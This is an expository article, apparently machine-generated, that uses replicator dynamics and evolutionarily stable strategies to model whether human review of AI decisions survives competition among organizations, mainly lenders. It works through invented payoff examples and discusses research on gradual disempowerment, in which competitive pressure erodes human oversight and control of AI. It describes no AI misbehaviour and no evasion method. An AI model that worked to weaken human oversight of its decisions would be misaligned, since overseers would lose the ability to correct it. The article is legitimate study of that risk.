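# Replicator Dynamics and Evolutionary Stability of Human Oversight among Competing Organizations

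## What does it mean for human oversight to spread or die out among organizations?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), or human review, means that a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect and can stop or change it. Only some organizations that use AI work this way. Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how common each way of operating becomes when the more successful ones spread through a population. Biologists developed it to explain animal behaviour, and a few researchers now use it to study how competition affects organizations that keep people involved in AI decisions.

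Suppose a hundred lenders license the same AI system to decide loan applications. At ninety of them, a loan officer reads every refusal before it goes out and can overturn it. The other ten send the system's decisions straight to applicants. They answer faster, within seconds, and save what the others spend on loan officers, but nobody catches a refusal based on a misread payslip, and some of those mistakes lead to complaints, lawsuits or lost customers. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) similarly compares a financial start-up built around AI that speeds up loan decisions with a traditional bank, to illustrate AI-driven businesses outperforming human-driven ones. The comparison isn't based on data from real lenders.

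The ninety lenders are reviewers and the ten are non-reviewers. A lender is a reviewer if an employee checks at least some decisions before they take effect and has the power to change them. An audit of last quarter's refusals may be useful, but it doesn't count as review because the applicants have already gone without their loans. Watching decisions without being able to alter them doesn't count either. A lender can check every decision, a random sample, only the exceptions (such as large loans or cases where the system reports low confidence), or nothing. Even the ninety reviewers check only refusals and let approvals through.

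*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) grades how closely individual chatbot users check what they are given. At the demanding end, users adopt a conclusion only after working through the reasoning themselves. Under "supervisory verification" they check facts and sources before using the output. Under "selective offloading" they let low-stakes tasks through and examine the rest, and under "instrumental delegation" they accept the output unless an error becomes obvious. The scale also fits firms fairly well. Most of the mathematics needs only two types of firm, but this simplification hides large differences in how much firms check. A lender that moves from checking every refusal to checking one in fifty still counts as a reviewer, although it has cut nearly all of the cost and lost most of the protection.

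### How a practice gains share

Human review can become less common in lending without anyone deciding that it should. Let x be the share of lenders that use human review ("reviewers"), starting at 0.9, and count a lender that doubles in size as two. If every reviewer keeps its loan officers and grows by 4% a year while non-reviewers grow by 8%, x falls to about 0.81 after twenty years and 0.67 after forty.

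Failure rates matter in the same way and can push in the opposite direction, for example if a run of wrongful refusals occasionally bankrupts a lender that skips review. Lenders can also copy a rival that seems to be doing well. A lender that does this is making a decision, but only about its own procedures.

The replicator equation covers all of this in one line. Suppose that the numbers of each type grow at a rate proportional to its average payoff, meaning its profit or whatever else governs its success. Write π_R for the average payoff of reviewers and π_N for that of non-reviewers. The average across the whole population is then xπ_R + (1 − x)π_N, and the share of reviewers changes at a rate of x times the gap between π_R and that average. A line of algebra turns this into

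dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ, where Δ = π_R − π_N.

Δ is the payoff advantage of reviewing; its sign determines whether reviewing spreads or declines, and its size affects how fast. The factor x is there because reviewing spreads from organizations that already do it, and the factor 1 − x because reviewers can gain share only from the remaining non-reviewers. Their product is largest when the market is evenly split and shrinks towards zero at either end, so a practice that is gaining share spreads slowly while it is rare, faster as it becomes common, and slowly again once most organizations have adopted it. At exactly x = 0 or x = 1 the share stops changing, so replicator dynamics cannot bring back a practice that has vanished.

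The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, and modellers still use it in much the same form. For instance, *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies it to AI companies, users and regulators at once, with a separate share for each group. Copying can produce the same equation as growth. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) derives it from pairs of individuals who compare payoffs, one of whom may then switch. Copying changes something only if the two individuals differ, and the chance that a randomly chosen pair differs is proportional to x(1 − x). Who copies whom, and how often organizations switch for reasons unrelated to payoff, can alter the result.

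Some invented numbers, chosen to be round, show the equation at work. A lender with no review staff, no mistakes and no faster rivals would earn 10 per period. Review costs 2. Unreviewed mistakes cost 3. When a reviewer and a non-reviewer compete for the same applicants, the non-reviewer's speed takes business worth 2 from the reviewer. That gives the following payoffs:

| | Competing with a reviewer | Competing with a non-reviewer |
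|---|---|---|
| A reviewer earns | 8 | 6 |
| A non-reviewer earns | 9 | 7 |

If lenders run into one another at random, reviewers average 6 + 2x and non-reviewers average 7 + 2x. Δ is therefore −1 whatever the share of reviewers. Starting from 90%, that share falls to 77% after one unit of time, then to 55%, 31% and 14%. (A unit here is the time in which a payoff gap of 1 multiplies the ratio of winners to losers by about 2.7.)

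If we ignore rivals, review is worth its price in this example because it costs 2 and prevents losses of 3. Lenders earn 8 each in a market where all of them review and 7 each in a market where none do. They still end up in the poorer market, because at every step non-reviewers earn more than the reviewers competing with them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Hila gives the same structure to the choice between verifying AI output and delegating to AI. But Hila assumes the ordering of the payoffs rather than measuring it, and the lending figures are also assumed. If mistakes had cost 5, Δ would have been +1 and review would have spread.

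### When a practice resists invasion

Now suppose every lender is a non-reviewer and one of them hires a loan officer. If reviewing grows from that tiny share, it has invaded. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in a 1973 paper on why animals often fight with restraint, and Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, dates the field to their work.

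The definition has two conditions. Write E(A, B) for what a user of strategy A earns against a user of strategy B. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T:

1. E(S, S) is at least as large as E(T, S); and
2. if those two are equal, E(S, T) is larger than E(T, T).

The order matters because the newcomer is rare, so nearly all of its encounters are with users of S. What each strategy earns against S therefore normally determines whether the newcomer spreads. The newcomer's few encounters with its own kind matter only when both strategies earn the same against S.

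In the lending example, not reviewing is evolutionarily stable. In a market of non-reviewers, each earns 7, while a lone reviewer earns 6. Reviewing fails the first condition for stability because a lone non-reviewer in a market of reviewers earns 9, while the reviewers earn 8.

The ESS definition does not mention time, whereas the replicator equation describes change over time. The two are connected by rest points, the shares at which dx/dt is zero. A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. With two strategies, this happens when dx/dt slopes downwards there as x increases. *Tripartite Evolutionary Game and Simulation Analysis of Healthcare Fraud Supervision* applies the same test to hospitals that choose between operating legally and illegally. At x = 0 the slope equals Δ, which in a market of non-reviewers is E(R, N) − E(N, N), or 6 − 7. These are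 the same two payoffs that the ESS definition compares, and because the slope is negative, the rest point is stable. At x = 1 the slope is −Δ, or +1, so even a small disturbance moves a market of reviewers further from that rest point.

Taylor and Jonker showed in 1978 that every ESS is a stable rest point of the replicator dynamics, under a technical condition that later mathematicians removed. The converse holds with two strategies, but with three or more, a stable rest point may not be an ESS.

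An ESS is stable only against the alternatives the modeller has listed, at the payoffs the modeller has assumed. It need not be good for anyone, as the example of the lenders earning 7 each shows.

### From animal contests to AI risk

Economists had a version of this argument before biologists did. Armen Alchian proposed in 1950 that firms can appear to know how to maximize profit even if they don't, because firms that happen to make money survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they do, and others imitate them. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea at length in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, a firm runs on routines, which are settled ways of doing things like hiring, pricing or handling a complaint. Routines persist from year to year and become more common as profitable firms expand. Reading refusals before they go out is a routine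 in this sense. Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes, and Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, repeats the comparison for firms that use AI, but cautions that routines, unlike genes, operate inside governance structures that people design. How far markets select firms in this way is disputed.

Writers on AI risk took up the argument because it describes how people could lose control even if no AI rebels and no one makes a reckless decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gives the fullest version, argues that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well largely because they need human work and cooperation. If AI systems become a cheaper and better substitute, economies and states would no longer depend on people, and people would lose much of the influence they now have without deliberately exercising it.

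Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode human oversight. As AI makes faster and eventually better decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand over control. They add that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power while a human expert takes years to train, that employers face taxes and labour rules that mostly don't apply to AI, and that firms will stop developing people's skills in any job they expect to automate. States are under similar pressure from rival states, above all in defence. According to the paper's summary, those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

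*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains much the same argument, with control slipping away through small decisions that each save time or money.

In terms of the replicator equation, Kulveit and colleagues claim that Δ is negative and stays negative however few reviewers remain. Their reasons concern the right quantities. As AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch, and its greater speed lets a non-reviewer take more business. But their argument about firms is verbal, and without figures for the payoffs one cannot tell whether the saving from dropping review exceeds the losses that review prevents. They also predict displacement without qualification in the summary, but in the discussion of firms they say only that strict oversight "would likely" bring a serious disadvantage, "potentially" one that a firm cannot survive.

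### What the existing models cover

Very little research works out those payoffs. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the evolution of delegation to AI among six directions for future research and call for deeper work on it. Most of the studies they review on delegation are laboratory experiments on what people do when a machine acts for them.

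Harré comes closest to the lending case. He imagines a population of firms, each run under a set of internal rules, and applies the replicator equation to the rule sets' shares. A rule set's fitness rises with how well the people and AI systems under it perform and complement one another, and falls with the cost of running the rules. Human oversight is one of several monitoring costs, alongside automated monitoring, so the equation does not isolate oversight's effect on a firm. Harré concludes that elaborate oversight spreads if the cooperation it secures is worth more than its overhead and declines otherwise, which is less one-sided than the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

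Other models describe behavior that resembles human review. Han summarizes a model of companies racing to develop an AI product, in which safe development costs money and is slower than unsafe development. Human review also costs money and takes time, but lending is not a race for a single large prize. In LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, AI researchers follow or violate ethical norms and copy one another, and a group avoids the risk of a shared loss only if enough of its members comply. A lender's mistakes, by contrast, first harm its own customers and finances. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users can monitor an AI system or trust it, so the checking happens outside the organization that built the system.

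*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares people who take suggestions from AI but do most of the work themselves with people who let AI produce most of the output. Under the paper's standard settings, letting AI do most of the work is the only evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in a population without group structure. This result cannot be applied directly to firms that hire people to check an AI, because it concerns individuals learning a skill, whose payoff is the skill they end up with.

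The results of the benchmark model in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) depend heavily on the payoffs it assumes. The model follows the share of tasks that go to AI between 2025 and 2045. For complex tasks, the human payoff is fixed at 1.2, while the AI payoff starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 a year, reaching only 0.9 by the end. The automated share of complex work therefore falls from 5% to below 1%. If the AI payoff for complex tasks rose by 0.05 a year instead, the rate assumed for routine tasks, it would match the human payoff in 2039 and the automated share would then start to rise.

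## When can an organization that reviews less displace those that review more?

In the lending example, unreviewed mistakes cost a flat 3 per period. That figure combines how often the AI makes a mistake with how much each mistake costs. Better AI makes fewer mistakes, but each one may cost just as much, so a fuller model separates the two. Its numbers are also invented.

### The condition for invasion

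Suppose an organization's AI system makes an error with probability e in each period, such as a month, and the organization loses L if nobody catches it. Review costs c per period and catches a fraction d of errors, so a reviewer expects to lose (1 − d)eL from errors and a non-reviewer expects to lose eL. When the two compete, the non-reviewer works faster and so takes business worth g from the reviewer.

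Let B be what an organization would earn with no errors, no review costs and no faster rivals. If organizations run into competitors at random, a reviewer faces a non-reviewer a fraction 1 − x of the time, and a non-reviewer faces a reviewer a fraction x of the time. Their average payoffs are

π_R = B − c − (1 − d)eL − (1 − x)g

π_N = B − eL + xg

and subtracting the second from the first gives

Δ = deL − c − g.

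The payoff difference between reviewers and non-reviewers does not depend on x, the share of reviewers. As reviewers become more common, each loses less business to faster rivals, but each non-reviewer takes more business from reviewers, and the loss and the gain always add up to g. A lone non-reviewer can therefore invade a population of reviewers if deL < c + g, and a lone reviewer can invade a population of non-reviewers if deL > c + g. The two types cannot coexist here, because that would require the payoff difference to depend on x.

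Suppose L = 100, d = 0.7, c = 0.8 and g = 0.4. If the AI errs in 2% of periods, review prevents an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.4, while the cost of review and the stolen business total 1.2. Δ is therefore +0.2, and review persists. If the error rate halves to 1%, review prevents an expected loss of only 0.7, while the total cost stays at 1.2. Δ is then −0.5, and under the replicator equation reviewers fall from 90% of the population to 10% in about nine units of time. Reviewers lose ground whenever the error rate e is below (c + g)/(dL) = 1.2/70, or about 1.71%.

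In this model, competition is responsible for the loss of full review only when the error rate is between 1.14% and 1.71%, a fairly narrow range. An organization with no rivals would keep full review as long as deL exceeded c, which happens at any error rate above 1.14%. Between 1.14% and 1.71%, competing organizations face the prisoner's dilemma of the lending example. At 1.5%, for instance, they would earn B − 1.25 each if all of them reviewed and B − 1.5 if none did, yet Δ is −0.15 and review dies out. Below 1.14%, full review costs more than it saves even for a monopolist. At 1%, organizations earn B − 1.0 without review and B − 1.1 with it, regardless of the effect on their customers. Competition at these lower error rates only speeds up a change that organizations would want anyway.

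Hiring better reviewers may not help. At an error rate of 1%, even a reviewer who caught every error would prevent a loss of only 1.0, which is less than the total cost of reviewing, 1.2. With the existing reviewers, c would have to fall below 0.3. An AI system can also displace review without becoming more accurate. At the 2% error rate, a non-reviewer has the advantage once its speed takes more than 0.6 in business from an organization that reviews.

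The value of 0.7 for d may also be too high. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators on hundreds of professional radiologists. Those with access to an AI diagnostic tool did about as well, on average, as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. They gave its predictions too little weight and didn't account for the fact that they and the AI were often looking at the same information. These radiologists were making diagnoses with AI advice rather than approving or stopping an AI's decisions. But a reviewer can make the same kind of mistake by overturning a correct decision, and d has to be reduced to account for the harm from those reversals.

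### Harm that falls on everyone

Uncaught errors can hurt organizations that had no part in them. A run of wrongful refusals might make the public distrust every lender, or lead a regulator to tighten the rules for all of them. Suppose the damage to each organization is h(1 − x), which grows with the share of non-reviewers. Both average payoffs fall by this amount, so it cancels in their difference, and Δ is still deL − c − g.

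With h = 5 and an error rate of 1.5%, organizations earn B − 1.25 each if all of them review and B − 6.5 if none do. Even so, Δ remains −0.15, and the population moves from full review to none as fast as it would without shared harm. Public distrust hurts a lender that reviews as much as the lender that caused it, so it never helps the reviewer gain on its rival.

A lender that carefully calculated its own profit would notice a small part of the damage it causes by dropping review. In a market of a hundred lenders, its decision raises the shared harm by 0.05 for every lender, including itself. Growth in market share depends on a lender's position relative to the others, and harm that falls equally on all of them doesn't change that position.

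The loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts would be a shared harm of this kind. It would affect nearly everybody, including the staff and owners of firms that had kept people in charge, so it would give those firms no advantage over the others, however large it became. People who foresaw it could act together, for example by passing a law, but market selection alone would not respond to it.

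Δ excludes harm to outsiders because L includes only the organization's own losses. An applicant who loses a house because she was wrongly refused a loan adds nothing to L unless she sues or tells other customers. Legal liability can turn some of that harm into a loss for the lender. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), who model liability for AI errors, find that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it induces them to monitor those systems. In the lending model, liability may not be enough to induce review. If it raises L from 100 to 150 at an error rate of 1%, review prevents a loss of 1.05, which is less than the 1.2 needed to make review worthwhile. Lenders that don't review then lose more from their errors but still have no financial reason to start reviewing.

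### Reviewing a little

Real organizations seldom choose between checking everything and checking nothing. Let each one choose a level of review r between 0 and 1, at a cost of cr. Its expected loss from uncaught errors is eL·exp(−kr), so each further step of review removes the same proportion of the errors that remain, and the first checks catch the most. That is reasonable if the organization starts with the decisions most likely to be wrong. Setting k = 1.204 makes full review catch 70% of errors, as before. Business stealing is now proportional to the difference in levels, so an organization loses g(r − r̄) to competitors whose average level is r̄, or gains if its own level is lower. Its payoff is

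π(r) = B − eL·exp(−kr) − cr − g(r − r̄).

Raising r slightly reduces the expected loss at a rate of keL·exp(−kr) and costs c + g. The best level is where the two are equal:

r* = (1/k) ln(keL/(c + g)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. The competitors' level r̄ shifts the payoff up or down but does not affect which r is best. An organization at r* therefore outperforms one at any other level whatever its competitors do, which makes r* evolutionarily stable.

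| Error rate | Δ, full review against none | Stable level r* | Errors caught at r* | Expected uncaught loss at r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.90 | 0.92 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 2% | +0.20 | 0.58 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1.5% | −0.15 | 0.34 | 34% | 1.0 |
| 1% | −0.50 | about 0 | about 0% | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | −0.85 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |

At an error rate of 1.5%, full review loses to no review, but a review level of 0.34 beats both. Some review survives until the error rate falls to about 1.00%, well below the 1.71% threshold that applies when the only choices are full review and none. This is because the first checks catch errors at a rate of 1.204 per unit of review, compared with an average of 0.7 for full review.

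However, partial review can displace full review. At 2%, organizations that check nothing cannot displace full reviewers, but organizations that review at 0.58 can, because they do better by 0.11 per period. Review persists in that market, but it catches half of the errors instead of 70%.

The last column of the table shows that the expected loss from uncaught errors stays the same as the error rate falls from 3% to 1%. At the stable level of review, this loss, eL·exp(−kr*), always equals (c + g)/k, which is about 1.0 here. Organizations respond to a better AI by cutting review just enough to cancel the improvement. They keep the savings, and their customers encounter as many uncaught errors as before. Further gains in accuracy reach customers only once organizations have stopped reviewing entirely. The exact cancellation depends on the exponential curve, but cutting review in response to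 better AI will always offset some of the improvement.

An organization without rivals would choose a higher level of review, since it would weigh the loss against c alone. That level is 0.92 at an error rate of 2%, 0.68 at 1.5%, and 0.34 at 1%. Competition lowers each of these levels by 0.34, so at 1% it removes a modest amount of review that would have been worth having. The all-or-nothing version of the model does not capture this effect.

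These results depend on the first checks being the most productive. If an organization can't tell which decisions are risky and checks a random sample, each check catches as much as the last. Its best policy is then to check everything or nothing, and the threshold returns to 1.71%. A fixed cost of keeping a review team could also eliminate partial review. At 1.5%, an organization at level 0.34 outperforms a non-reviewer by only 0.096 per period, so a fixed cost of 0.1 would be enough.

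### Gradual and sudden replacement

Human employment can also fall gradually or suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and copies of an AI system form competing firms. It calculates the highest output per worker, adjusted for what the workers cost, that a firm could achieve at each human share of its workforce. If the curve of these values is concave (bulges upwards in the middle), mixed firms do best, and they gradually employ fewer people as AI improves. If it is convex (sags in the middle), firms are either all human or all AI, and the human firms go out of business together once AI firms become cheaper.

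In one of their numerical examples, the AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.4, on a scale where human specialists score 9 at their own task and 1 at the other. A mixed firm smoothly cuts its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero, which it reaches at a skill of about 3.30. A second example holds the AI's task skills at 4 and improves its coordination, meaning how well its copies work together as a firm grows. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when production by AI alone becomes cheaper than production by people alone and the firm drops all of them at once. The curve can also change shape as coordination improves, so employment may decline gradually before it drops suddenly.

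Imas and colleagues' model closely parallels the review model. If a firm chooses a review level between 0 and 1 and checking has diminishing returns, the problem is concave and review declines gradually. Random sampling or a large fixed cost brings back the abrupt switch. But Imas and colleagues count jobs, which don't measure review, since a firm can employ hundreds of people who never look at an AI's decisions, or three who approve all of them. Wages in their model also adjust, so human firms can stay competitive by paying less until pay falls to what people could get outside the industry. The review model holds c fixed. They stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

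"Sudden" in their model also means a jump at a certain level of AI capability, and they don't say how long the change takes. Under replicator dynamics, the share of reviewers would still fall slowly just past the threshold, because Δ would be close to zero. At an error rate of 1.7%, Δ is −0.01, and the share would take about 440 units of time to fall from 90% to 10%, compared with nine at an error rate of 1%.

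A smoothly changing average can also hide abrupt differences in how individual workers check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. In this model, arbitrarily small differences in how well two workers verify can make them behave very differently. An organization at level 0.34 might therefore have a third of its staff checking carefully and the rest hardly checking at all.

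### The rising price of attention

So far c has stayed at 0.8 while the AI improved, but there is good reason to think it would rise. A loan officer who finds two mistakes in a hundred refusals has some reason to keep reading them. If she finds a mistake only every few months, she may start clicking "approve" without reading, and the lender can't easily tell, since almost everything she approves is correct.

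Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a result that includes theirs as a special case in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An employer gives a worker a task together with an AI's answer, which is wrong with probability p (the e of the lending model). The worker chooses how much effort to put into checking it. More effort makes her more likely to correct a wrong answer, but with diminishing returns, and each increase in effort is harder on her than the last. The employer sees whether the final output is correct but not how much effort she made. Both are rational and know the error rate. Pay can never be negative, so the employer can't fine the worker for mistakes.

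Suppose the employer pays a worker a bonus R for each correct output. Her effort matters only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, so the expected gain from a little more effort is proportional to pR. When p is small, she can collect nearly all of the bonuses without checking. To keep her checking as the AI improves, the employer has to raise R in proportion to 1/p.

Suppose, as Yin and colleagues also do, that effort z catches a fraction z of errors and costs the worker z²/2. She then chooses z = pR, where p is the AI's error rate and R is the bonus. For her to catch 70% of errors, the bonus must be 35 when the AI errs 2% of the time and 70 when it errs 1% of the time. She receives this bonus on almost every task, while her effort costs her about 0.25.

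Bonuses for a perfect month or for agreeing with a colleague don't solve the problem, and neither does paying only for the outputs that the employer spot-checks. Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on the number of correct outputs and never falls as that number rises, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. More elaborate schemes might slow this growth considerably, from 1/p to roughly the logarithm of 1/p, but they can't stop it.

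Better AI therefore weakens review twice. In the lending model, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% takes Δ from +0.2 to −0.5, because review catches fewer errors. If c doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 at the same time, Δ falls to −1.3. The threshold for full review rises from 1.71% to about 1.82%, and partial review, which could survive down to an error rate of 1.00%, now disappears at about 1.33%. (This exaggerates somewhat, because it scales the whole cost of review with 1/e, including the desks and software.)

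Real workers don't know the AI's exact error rate, although the theorem assumes they do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' misperceptions of an AI's capability affect their effort as the AI improves. A worker who overestimates the AI will presumably stop checking sooner. Reviewers who rarely see an error may also lose the skill to recognize one. According to *The Institutional Window* (2026), the share of cases that people must handle themselves to stay skilled rises as the AI becomes more reliable.

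Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work lists three ways a rational manager might respond even when people and AI together would produce the best outcome. The firm can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already reached a similar result to the third, in which an employer who wants effort from a human decision-maker invests less in making the AI reliable.

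But the best choice for one employer may not survive competition. Suppose a lender uses an AI with a 2% error rate and reviews everything, while its rival uses one with a 1% error rate and reviews nothing. The first loses 0.6 to uncaught errors, 0.8 to review and 0.4 to its faster rival, for a total of 1.8. The second loses only 1.0. Of the three responses, only going without review spreads at these numbers.

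Yin and colleagues propose that employers avoid the paradox by planting errors in a small share of the AI's answers and paying a bonus only when the worker corrects one of these errors. The worker's reward for paying attention then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not how many the AI makes. With the same simple curves, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 14 for each one corrected is enough to make her catch 70% of errors, at an average cost in bonuses of about 0.49 per task however good the AI becomes.

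In tests, the scheme cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% on a survey dataset and about 70% on a protein dataset. But the labellers were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the model assumes. A lender would also need to know the right answer to every planted case, make the planted mistakes look like real ones, and catch the ones its staff missed before they reached an applicant. Even then, planted errors would only stop c from rising. The AI would still make fewer real errors for the reviewer to catch, so at an error rate of 1%, Δ would be −0.5 at best.

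Reducing the effort of checking would do more. Cachon told a Wharton panel that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes, and the Wharton summary of his work with Bastani recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so people know where to look. In the lending model, predictable weaknesses correspond to a larger k. If the first few checks catch most errors, a low level of review can survive at error rates where it would otherwise disappear.

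### Fewer errors, but larger ones

All of this assumes that L stays at 100 as e falls, but L might rise. An organization that trusts its AI may give it bigger decisions, moving from car loans to commercial mortgages. The remaining errors may also be strange ones that nobody planned for. If L doubles whenever e halves, eL stays constant and review keeps its value. At an error rate of 1%, L would have to exceed 171 for full review to remain competitive.

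That is a serious objection to the first half of the argument, and the size of L in any real industry is an empirical matter. The objection is weaker against the second half. Yin and colleagues score each output as right or wrong, so the pay needed to keep a worker attentive depends on how rare errors are, not on how much damage they do. Suppose L doubles to 200 as the error rate halves to 1%, and c doubles to 1.6. Review still prevents an expected loss of 1.4, but Δ is −0.6. L would have to reach 286, nearly three times its starting value, before full review could survive.

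An employer could tie the worker's reward to the size of the loss she prevents. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives some reason to expect this to work. In its model, a person who trusts an AI follows its advice unless she is more accurate than the AI by at least the cost of her effort divided by what is at stake. If the effort costs 2 and the stakes are 20, she has to be at least ten percentage points more accurate before she stops deferring, but if the stakes are 200, one point is enough. The stakes have to be her own, though, and a mortgage error that ruins the lender may cost the loan officer no more than a car-loan error does.

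L also has a ceiling, since an organization can't lose more than it is worth. If a lender worth 120 makes an error that does 500 of damage, its L is 120, and creditors and customers bear the rest. An L of 120 is below the 171 required for review at a 1% error rate, even with c unchanged.

Large, rare errors help review most if they hit many non-reviewers at once, as they might if every lender licensed the same AI system. Suppose non-reviewers outgrow reviewers by 2% a year, but once in fifty years a shared failure destroys 80% of their business and leaves the reviewers untouched. Averaged over good and bad years, the annual gap still favours the non-reviewers by about 0.4 percentage points. But forty-nine good years multiply their size relative to the reviewers by 2.64, and the bad year cuts that to 0.53, about half their initial relative size. A replicator equation that uses average payoffs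 would instead predict that the non-reviewers gain ground. The failure can save human review, however, only if some reviewers are still in business when it comes and have been checking closely enough to catch it.

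## When do both kinds of organization coexist, and when does the starting point decide?

In the lending model so far, Δ is the same at every share of reviewers, so one kind of lender always takes over. For both kinds to coexist lastingly, or for the starting point to decide the outcome, Δ must change with that share.

The simplest way to let Δ change is along a straight line:

Δ(x) = α + γx.

Here α is the advantage of a lone reviewer in a market of non-reviewers, and γ is how much that advantage changes as the share of reviewers rises from 0 to 1. In the notation of the ESS definition, α is E(R, N) − E(N, N) and α + γ is E(R, R) − E(N, R). Assuming a straight line still covers every two-strategy game in which organizations meet in random pairs, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) shows.

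### Four outcomes and their games

A straight line that isn't zero everywhere crosses zero at most once, so the signs of Δ at its two ends settle the outcome.

| Δ when almost nobody reviews (α) | Δ when almost everybody reviews (α + γ) | Outcome | Matching game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Review takes over | Harmony game |
| Negative | Negative | Review dies out | Prisoner's dilemma |
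| Positive | Negative | Stable mix | Snowdrift |
| Negative | Positive | All or none, depending on the start | Stag hunt |

If the signs differ, Δ is zero at x* = −α/γ. The sign of Δ on each side of x* determines whether the population stays there. If Δ is positive just below x* and negative just above, the share of reviewers rises when it is below x* and falls when it is above, so the mix is stable. If Δ is negative just below x* and positive just above, any small departure grows, and x* is a threshold.

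The games differ in when an organization benefits from keeping review. In a prisoner's dilemma, an organization earns more by dropping review, whatever its rivals do, although all of them would earn more if all kept it. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow, and each would rather the other shovelled but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. Review is similarly worthwhile when few other organizations do it, but not when nearly all do. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Review is likewise worthwhile only when most rivals also review. In the harmony game there is no conflict, because review is worthwhile whatever rivals do.

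Strictly, each name refers to a full ranking of the four payoffs, which *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) sets out. The replicator equation needs only the two signs, and *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) classifies the games that way. The difference matters for lending because, at an error rate of 1%, review dies out as it does in a prisoner's dilemma, but lenders earn more when nobody reviews, so they face no dilemma.

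### Customers who pay for a human check

Take that error rate of 1%, at which Δ is −0.5. Now suppose some applicants will pay extra for a decision that a person has looked at. A lender that is alone in offering this can charge a good deal for it. As more lenders offer it, they compete for the same applicants and the premium falls. Let the premium be worth m(1 − x) to each reviewer, so that

Δ = −0.5 + m(1 − x).

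With m = 1, Δ is 0.5 − x, which is zero when half the lenders review. At 40% Δ is +0.1 and the share of reviewers grows, while at 60% Δ is −0.1 and the share shrinks, so the even mix is stable. A share that starts at 90% falls to 55% in about ten units of time, and one that starts at 10% rises to 45% in the same time.

If the premium is too small (m below 0.5), even a lone reviewer loses money by reviewing, and the practice disappears. Even a very large premium doesn't produce full review, because it shrinks to nothing as the last lenders start reviewing. At m = 5, the mix is 90% reviewers.

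That ceiling depends on the assumed shape of the premium. Suppose instead that customers spend a fixed total on reviewed service, equal to 0.25 per lender in the market, and that the lenders who review split it evenly. The stable mix is again 50%. But if the total reaches 0.5 per lender, each reviewer's share offsets the disadvantage of reviewing even when every lender reviews, so they all do.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested with a large European savings bank whether customers benefit when a person takes part in AI-based investment advice. Customers relied more on advice with human involvement and were financially better off as a result. Less encouragingly for review, this reliance didn't come from a belief that a person and an AI together give better advice. The paper attributes it to the emotional appeal of having a person involved.

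People may rely on advice without paying more for it, and the premium in the example is a higher price. Even if customers do pay more for the presence of a person, a lender could print a loan officer's name on each letter and collect the premium without checking anything. It would save most of the cost of review and outcompete lenders that do check. The market might then settle into a mix of lenders that don't review and lenders that only appear to.

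### Equal payoffs, unequal protection

In a stable mix both kinds of lender must earn the same, since otherwise the more profitable kind would still be growing. At m = 1 each earns B − 0.8. Reviewers spend 0.8 on checking and lose business to faster rivals, but the premium and the prevented errors exactly offset these losses. Equal profits therefore don't show that review costs nothing or achieves nothing.

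Lenders each earn B − 0.8 in the mixed population, more than if nobody reviewed (B − 1.0) or everybody did (B − 1.1). Their average earnings would peak at 45% reviewers, but would be barely higher there.

The replicator equation does not guarantee that the mix is good for everyone else, however. The average expected loss from uncaught errors is 0.65 per lender, compared with 0.3 under full review. Adding the shared harm from the previous section, with h = 5, makes the lenders worse off too. That harm falls equally on reviewers and non-reviewers, so the mix stays at 50%, but each lender now earns B − 3.3, compared with B − 1.1 if all of them reviewed.

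### When others come to expect review

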